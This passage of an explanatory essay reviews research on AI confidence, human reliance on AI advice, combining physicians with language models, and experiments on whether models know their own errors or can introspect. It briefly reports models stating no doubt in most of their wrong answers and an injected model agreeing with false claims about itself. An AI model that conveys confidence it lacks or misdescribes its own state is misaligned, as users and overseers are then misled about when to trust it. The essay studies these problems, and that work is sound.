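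Much of the earlier research used AI systems that choose between a few labels and give each a probability. Language models often have far more knowledge than the person they advise, which makes their answers harder to improve on. They also explain their answers in fluent prose, which can make a wrong answer convincing.

### What the person has to contribute

Berger and colleagues describe advice with a simple model. A person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*. There are two possible answers, and the errors are independent. The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, and reconsiders only if the two differ. She switches to the AI's answer with probability *a* when it is right and with probability *b* when it is wrong. Her final accuracy is

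*P* = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*ma*

The three terms cover the cases in which both are right, she correctly keeps her answer, and she correctly changes it.

Always following the AI would give an accuracy of *m*. Comparing the two shows that the pair beats the AI only if

(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) > [*m*/(1 − *m*)] / [*h*/(1 − *h*)]

The left side is how many times as likely she is to reject wrong advice as right advice. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by hers. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the requirement quickly becomes severe:

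| Accuracy of the AI | Cases in which only the person is right | How many times as likely she must be to reject wrong advice as right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 14% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 7% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 8.1 |

When an AI is much more accurate than the person it advises, she has few errors to correct and many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If she also struggles with the same cases as the AI, she can correct even fewer. The AI's stated confidence could help her decide which advice to reject, but only if it is lower when the AI is wrong and she relies less on advice given with low confidence.

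### Showing a confidence score

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight hard medical questions after reading the model's response, and they could also follow its links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

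| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score | 61.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI about 6 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people less likely to check the answer. They clicked on links in 32% of trials, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information.

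The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and every group did better than that. But no group worked without the AI, so the study can't show that people did better with it than they would have alone. The researchers also balanced the questions by how uncertain the AI was. If that made high uncertainty about as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the uncertainty displays could not have helped anyone tell which answers were right.

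*Engaging with AI* (2025) reported a better result. Participants first used an AI system without added support, then with it. Once they could see the system's confidence, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations hardly changed their reliance, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, people can rely on an AI more sensibly without outperforming it.

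Earlier research also gave mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews one study which found that a confidence score helped people adjust their trust but wasn't enough to improve joint decisions, and another which found that joint accuracy could improve when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence may help people who reject good advice too often by persuading them to accept more of it, but it would do harm if they already accepted too much advice.

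### What people think "confidence" means

People can misunderstand an AI system's confidence even when it gives a percentage instead of a phrase such as "fairly sure". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

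The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers came with a label, a percentage or wording that expressed high or low confidence, while others came with sources or nothing extra. The type of display had a small effect on how much people trusted the chatbot. They trusted it slightly more when it used labels than when it used percentages, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

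These comparisons combined high- and low-confidence displays, so they show that the format mattered little but don't test whether people would treat "30%" differently from "85%". Each participant also judged only one answer, so they couldn't learn how often the chatbot was right at each level of confidence, as partners in the contrast task could when they got feedback.

### What a model's wording conveys

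Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information this loses. The 301 participants read answers from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

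The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them any better at telling whether it was right.

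The researchers also had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. To see what would happen if the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, they selected the estimates people made when the wording and the confidence happened to match. Those estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

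However, their own answers didn't become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who worked with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which of the other three is right. They can still use the warning to look for more information or ask an expert, but participants had to answer on the spot.

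Current models answer many more such questions correctly than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did, but their wording remains a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They were wrong in 64% of the answers they hedged and 40% of those they didn't. Hedging was therefore somewhat informative, but it scored only 0.56 on the same scale.

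### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

People who decide together tend to match each other's confidence, and something similar can happen with an AI system. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and then another 40 alone. They were right about 64% of the time without help. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall.

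When participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't change. Most were already overconfident, and the AI was more confident still, so moving closer to it made their calibration worse. The shift partly persisted when participants worked alone again. Feedback on each answer weakened the shift, presumably because people could see how often they were wrong.

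The drift also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. At first, more accurate participants tended to be more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.17). It fell to 0.06 when they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, and neither value differed significantly from zero. In one version of the task, the computer settled disagreements by the maximum-confidence rule, which relies on confidence indicating accuracy. So even a well-calibrated AI could make its partner's confidence less useful.

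Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Every participant worked with an AI whose average confidence was about 80%, so the study had no control group to show how confidence would have changed with practice alone. Participants with worse calibration also made less accurate joint decisions, but the drift need not have caused this, because someone who is bad at predicting incomes will tend to be both more overconfident and a less useful partner.

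### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

People can rely on AI advice too little or too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines under-reliance as keeping one's own answer when the AI disagrees and is right, and over-reliance as switching when the AI disagrees and is wrong. Berger and colleagues measured both in ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging news headlines. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its confidence or a probability.

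The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it wrongly disagreed, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. They missed a right answer because they relied on the AI too little in about 14% of all cases, and because they relied on it too much in fewer than 3%.

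Berger and colleagues compared advice with a method in which a person and the AI answer independently and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks any tie. They simulated this method using decisions people had made without help. The method was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

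Much of this advantage seems to come from following the AI more often. In 100 typical cases, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who received advice were right in about 18 of the 34, and tie-breakers in about 21, but always following the AI would also have given 21 right answers. The tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

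In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of initial confidence lowered a participant's odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their own accuracy was only 49.8% after seeing its answers. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. Confidence helps people resist bad advice, but when it doesn't track their accuracy, it also keeps them from correcting their mistakes.

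Over-reliance may be a greater danger with language models, because their fluent explanations can persuade people when the evidence is weak. Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues agreed with more than half of the model's wrong answers, although they could look things up. Even specialists sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). But the AI also helped them correct their own errors, especially with extremely rare diseases, which they had been least able to diagnose alone.

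### Doctors and models that make different mistakes

The best evidence that people can improve on a stronger AI comes from medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had made for 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the models' lists with the physicians'. The physicians never saw the models' diagnoses, so the models couldn't have influenced their answers.

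A diagnosis gets one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight that depended on how accurate the physicians as a group, or the particular model, had been on other cases. Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weight. Their first choices are pneumonia, asthma and an inflamed heart lining, but all three lists have a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 1.5 points and every other diagnosis gets 1, so the clot tops the combined list although it was first on none of the three lists.

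Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding a single physician still improved every model. Groups of physicians and models also did better than groups of either kind alone. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. Physicians and models also tended to make different mistakes, so they were more likely to agree on a correct diagnosis than on a wrong one.

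This gain did not require stated confidence. Each list ranked diagnoses by how likely its author thought they were, but the weights came from track records. Zöller and colleagues also caution that their cases may have left out many easy ones, so the improvement in a clinic could be smaller. The best model gained least from adding physicians, which suggests that newer and stronger models would gain even less. They would benefit only if doctors could catch some of their remaining errors.

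### Handing over the uncertain cases

An AI system's confidence can also determine which cases a person sees. Suppose the system has low confidence in 20% of cases and gets 60% of those right. Handing them to people raises overall accuracy by 2 percentage points if people get 70% of them right, but lowers it by 1 point if people get only 55% right. People can therefore be much less accurate than the AI on average and still help, if they are more accurate on the cases where its confidence is low.

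*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found this pattern in a fact-checking task. The model was well calibrated and beat human raters when its confidence was high, but the raters were more accurate when its confidence was low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had less success with a wider range of tasks. Its best methods for combining human and AI answers reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. People struggled with many of the same questions as the AI, and the AI's confidence was not a good enough guide to which questions people would answer better.

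*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that good calibration isn't enough to identify those cases. If a model's stated confidence were always 75%, like Ana's, it would give no reason to hand over one case rather than another.

Helping people with uncertain cases can also do little to correct the AI's mistakes. In the study of diverse tasks, an aid that used the AI's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on uncertain questions that the AI had answered correctly, where their help wasn't needed. On those the AI had answered wrongly, the gain was only 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

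## Must useful confidence come from self-knowledge?

A hospital that sends its AI system's least certain diagnoses to a doctor needs a number that separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. The system could provide that number by reporting how sure it is. A second program trained on the system's past mistakes could also provide it, and then the system wouldn't need to represent anything about itself.

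### Accuracy, privileged access and self-representation

Suppose Dina says "90%" on some trials and "60%" on others, and is right at those rates. An assistant who has kept a record of her answers writes down the same number on each trial without asking her. Emil will be right equally often whichever source he uses to decide when to follow her. If he only wants accurate answers, all that matters is how often she is right at each level of confidence, regardless of where the number came from.

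Even when a system reports its own confidence, part of a useful estimate can come from outside the system. For example, Elahi and colleagues recalibrated each language model's confidence before combining it with another's.

A system has privileged access when it has information about its own states that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for machines, under which an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. As a contrast, the paper describes a man who wakes up and reads the thermometer an experimenter used to take his temperature while he slept. He learns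 whether he has a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

Explicit self-representation, by contrast, means that a system registers a fact about its own state in a form it can reason with and report. When the typists' fingers slowed after errors they hadn't noticed, the typists had private information about those errors but didn't represent it explicitly. The people who defended choosing a jam they had never chosen had an explicit account of their own thinking, but it was wrong.

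### A test of what self-knowledge adds

A report from the system itself can still be useful, because it may contain evidence that nobody else has. If Dina blinked just as the target appeared, her past answers won't reveal it. A report may also be easier to get, since she can say "I blinked" in a second, while an observer would need a camera. And it may be more informative than past performance when a task is unfamiliar. Her record on contrast judgments is a poor guide to how well she identifies smells, but she may notice that she has no idea what she is smelling.

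All these reasons imply that a self-report should improve even the best outside prediction of whether an answer is right. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right given everything an outsider can observe, and *q* the chance given the same information plus the self-report. The report then lowers the average Brier score by

average of (*y* − *p*)² − average of (*y* − *q*)² = average of (*q* − *p*)²

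The two sides are equal because the average of *y* is *q* for every combination of outside information and self-report, so the cross term in the expansion averages to zero. If the report never changes the outsider's estimate, it adds nothing.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and half the questions are of each kind. It labels its answers "sure" on easy questions and "unsure" on hard ones. If a listener knows only that the model is right 70% of the time, these labels improve the Brier score of the listener's predictions from 0.21 to 0.17. A listener who can already tell which questions are hard gains nothing. Now suppose the model labels half of its hard answers "very unsure", and is right on 30% of those and 70% of the other hard ones. The score then improves from 0.17 to 0.15 even for the listener who can judge difficulty, so the labels must give that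 listener information beyond difficulty.

Comparing the accuracy of self-reports and outside predictions can't show whether self-reports add information. A self-report could be less accurate than an outside prediction and still add information to it, or be equally accurate and add none. Most studies make only this comparison, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### Judging oneself and judging a stranger

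Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, tested whether people judge their own decisions better than an observer can. They analysed data from 24 pairs of women who didn't know each other. One woman heard two tones, decided which was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other watched her in silence and guessed the rating. The researchers calculated how well each set of ratings separated the right answers from the wrong ones, on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1.

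| Who gave the rating | What she could use | Metacognitive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The woman doing the task | The tones and her own experience | 0.60 |
| The observer | The tones, the answer and the other woman's behaviour | 0.59 |
| The observer | The answer and behaviour, without the tones | 0.53 |
| The woman herself, in a later session | A silent video of herself | 0.53 |

An observer who could hear the tones did about as well as the woman who was deciding. The data were about six times as likely if the two did equally well as if they differed. Observers relied heavily on how quickly she answered, which accounted for 42% of the link between her confidence and their guesses.

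Vuillaume and colleagues conclude that doing the task oneself brings no privileged access, but the observers also heard the tones and could judge them independently. If an observer thought the first tone was higher and the other woman chose the second, the observer had good reason to give a low rating. Her own judgment of the tones could have made up for private information that she lacked. The comparison also doesn't show whether the two ratings together would have predicted errors better than either alone.

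When the silent video removed that advantage, people judged themselves no more accurately than they judged strangers. Any private signal was apparently gone by the time they watched the recording, so this result is weak evidence about what they could sense while deciding.

The brain may also use different mechanisms for the two tasks, even if people do both equally accurately. *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain* (Suzuki, 2022) describes a study that linked judgments about one's own mind and about other minds to different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. But both kinds of judgment use many of the same public cues. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people also attribute more confidence to an agent that answers quickly, gets the answer right or has an easier task.

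### Confidence decoded from the brain

Machines can detect more than a stranger can. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017) estimated people's confidence using electrodes on the scalp. Participants saw an Arctic scene for a quarter of a second and decided whether there was a polar bear among the penguins. For each person, the researchers trained a program on 288 trials to predict from brain signals and response time whether an answer was right. They then weighted each person's vote in the remaining trials by the predicted probability that it was right.

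Groups formed in this way made better decisions than groups that used a majority vote or weighted votes by reported confidence. However, the program had learned from each person's past errors, while the researchers used the reported confidence as it stood. Rescaling the reports didn't help significantly, but it would have been fairer to train a second program to predict accuracy from them.

In another experiment, partners saw each other's answers and confidence after each trial. They made almost 50% more errors than people who worked alone, and their reported confidence was no longer related to accuracy. A method that doesn't depend on reports could be valuable in such a group. But the result comes from only 14 people, who were different from those in the other experiments.

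*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to testing whether one measure improves prediction beyond the others. Ten people watched dark videos of a corridor or a military outpost and decided whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. The researchers compared a program that used brain signals, response time and reported confidence with versions that each lacked one of these. Leaving out reported confidence made groups of two to eight people less accurate in both tasks. Leaving out brain signals did too, though less consistently in the outpost task.

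People's reports therefore contained information that was missing from the electrode recordings and response times, and the recordings contained information that people hadn't reported. Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. The researchers formed all the groups afterwards from the same ten people, so the 252 possible groups of five, for example, were far from independent. The program also had no direct measure of how hard each scene was, so the reports may have added only that a figure was difficult to see, which an outsider watching the same video could have noticed.

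### Can a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

Language models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can give two models exactly the same information. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained the large models Qwen and Llama to predict whether each of the two would answer exam questions correctly. They gave the predictor only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in the other.

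| What the predictor saw | Whose answers | Sensitivity with Qwen as predictor | Sensitivity with Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Qwen's | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Question only | Llama's | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question and answer | Qwen's | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Question and answer | Llama's | 0.88 | 0.79 |

If each model had useful private information, each should be the best judge of itself. But Qwen predicted Llama's errors at least as well as Llama did, and much better once it could see the answers. Qwen is the stronger model, so it can often tell that an answer is wrong because it knows the right one. With only the questions visible, Qwen's lead over Llama was slightly larger on its own answers than on Llama's, which could be a trace of self-knowledge, but with the answers visible, its lead was larger on Llama's. Tests with other models also showed no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

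Xiao and colleagues found that a record of many models' mistakes was more useful than self-prediction. They trained a small Qwen model on the records of eight models, including itself, and it predicted its own errors better than a copy trained only on its own record (0.87 against 0.84). It also judged the large Llama model's answers far better than Llama's own untrained estimates did (0.85 against 0.58).

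The researchers also tested the outside predictor on a set of trivia questions it hadn't been trained for. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to about 10 percentage points. The target model's own confidence had a larger error on the same questions, about 16 points, so the rise doesn't show that self-reports are more reliable on unfamiliar tasks. A sample of known answers, 5% of the new data set, reduced the outside predictor's error to 3 points.

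Different models tend to get the same questions wrong, which could hide any private knowledge a model has about its own accuracy. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for such knowledge with probes, small programs trained to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes used either the model's own activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, or those of other models given the same question. Overall, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's activations could be used to predict another's success.

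When the researchers looked only at questions where two models differed, each model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's activations did. They found no such advantage in mathematics. This makes sense because the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem, while whether a model remembers a fact depends on that model's training.

The factual advantage was small. In a version of the analysis that included a larger model, the published figures imply that probes of a model's own activations scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because if two models differ, any sign that one will succeed is a sign that the other will fail. The probes, rather than the models' own reports, do seem to have detected some private information about factual recall, but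 not enough to be of much use to a listener.

### Probes and stated confidence

Even if a model's activations contain information about its accuracy, its stated confidence may not convey it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two in five open models. After the models had answered, probes that read their activations separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated percentages did, by 0.10 for factual questions, 0.15 for logic and 0.07 for mathematics. Part of this gap may come from training, because the probes were trained on questions with known answers, while the models only stated a number.

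A model's stated confidence may be a separate signal from the one that tracks its accuracy, rather than a distorted version of it. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and their confidence, then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Miao and Ungar found that the pattern of activations that best predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the stated confidence.

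Probes can also seem to reveal more than they do. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether a small model's activations add anything to what an outsider can already see. A probe used the activations behind the first 48 fragments of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. The test included only cases in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe's sensitivity was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities the model had given to its own words.

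That apparently strong inner signal may partly reflect differences in puzzle difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, those probabilities plus a few facts about the question predicted success as well as the activations did. Adding the activations improved sensitivity by about 0.05, which could have been chance. When Kirin held difficulty equal by comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe still ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. But another language model that read the same 48 fragments did about as well, so much of the information was already in the text. Once the original model had answered the same puzzle several times, the probe added nothing measurable beyond how often those answers agreed.

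### Introspection experiments

Researchers have also asked models directly about their internal states. Song and colleagues had four models write a sentence and then report whether their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being told to write a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their answers were no more accurate for their own temperature than for another model's, and no better than chance for either.

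Temperature is a hard test, though, because the setting takes effect after the model has calculated the probabilities of the next word. There may be nothing inside the model for it to detect. That problem may not apply when the model estimates whether an answer is right.

Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have given mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this advantage often disappeared outside simple settings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, as a model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself,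 and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behavioural tendencies, but that success on one task doesn't easily carry over to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also calls the evidence mixed.

The most direct experiments change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models from Anthropic, the AI company where he works. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case the model immediately said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything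 from which it could have inferred the answer.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the right strength and place. In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have used a trace of its earlier internal state to decide whether it had intended the word.

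Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable settings, the models detected an injection in 54% and 32% of trials, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. When one of them, Qwen, named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time. Neither model reported an injection in control trials without one. But injections made Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, it said it felt as though it had hands, although it claimed to detect an injected thought more often.

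*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how open models detect disturbances. Some internal features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". The ability appears only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training also affects how readily a model reports a disturbance. When the researchers removed one model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7%.

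A model would be useful to a listener if it could tell that something was wrong, even without knowing what, much like a person who says "I'm not sure" without knowing why. But an injected concept is not an ordinary mistake. To show that this ability can improve confidence reports, researchers would have to find that the same mechanism responds when a model is about to give a wrong answer, and that adding the model's report makes the best outside prediction more accurate.

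### Signals that engineers can read

Shea and colleagues' argument for explicit metacognition starts from the fact that one brain has no access to another's reliability signals. But engineers who run a language model can copy its activations at every step and train a probe to estimate confidence from them. Two agents could then share confidence without either representing its own reliability. The engineers might also extract the strength of the evidence and its noise separately, which would help unequal partners most.

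Self-report may therefore be less necessary in AI than between people. This doesn't count against the hypothesis about human evolution, because early humans couldn't read one another's private signals with electrodes or probes. But this comparison suggests that groups benefit from explicit metacognition because people lack better ways to access those signals, not because useful confidence has to come from self-knowledge.

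Many AI systems are closed, however. Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through their stated confidence, because outsiders can't access their activations. For a user, or for an agent built by another company, a self-report may be one of the few signals available. Self-reports from these two models were also fairly informative. On mathematical questions, the confidence they stated after answering had a sensitivity of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the open models.

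Outsiders can instead ask a closed model the same question several times, which costs more, or train a predictor on its public record of answers. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor also worked on models whose records it wasn't trained on, and for one of them, its estimates were slightly better than the model's own untrained estimates (0.88 against 0.86). A company could also probe its own model and publish the resulting confidence with each answer, but users would have to trust the company, which has a reason to make the answers it sells look reliable.

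The best way to find out whether a closed model's stated confidence is useful is to build the strongest possible outside predictor of whether its answers are correct, using the question, the answer, other models' opinions and the agreement between repeated answers. Researchers could then add the stated confidence and see whether predictions improve, first on familiar questions and then on a kind of task that is new to the predictor. If they improved only on the new tasks, stated confidence would be most useful where there is no track record.

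### Why success would not establish consciousness

If a model's self-report passed this test, that would show that the report carries information the outsider lacked. A phone's battery gauge also gives people information they lack, about how long the phone will last, but this doesn't mean the phone is aware of its battery. Implicit metacognition in people similarly doesn't require awareness.

Lindsey's experiments come closer to showing explicit self-representation. He requires a model's description of its state to be accurate, to depend on that state, and to do so internally rather than through the model's own earlier words. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it, but he has only indirect evidence for this. Meeting all four requirements would show only that a model can register and report some of its internal states, and he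 leaves open whether models have any subjective experience.

A model's descriptions of its inner life are also weak evidence that it is conscious, because it has learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe theirs. Inaccurate descriptions wouldn't show that it isn't conscious, since people who defend choosing a jam they never chose are badly wrong about their own minds and are plainly conscious.
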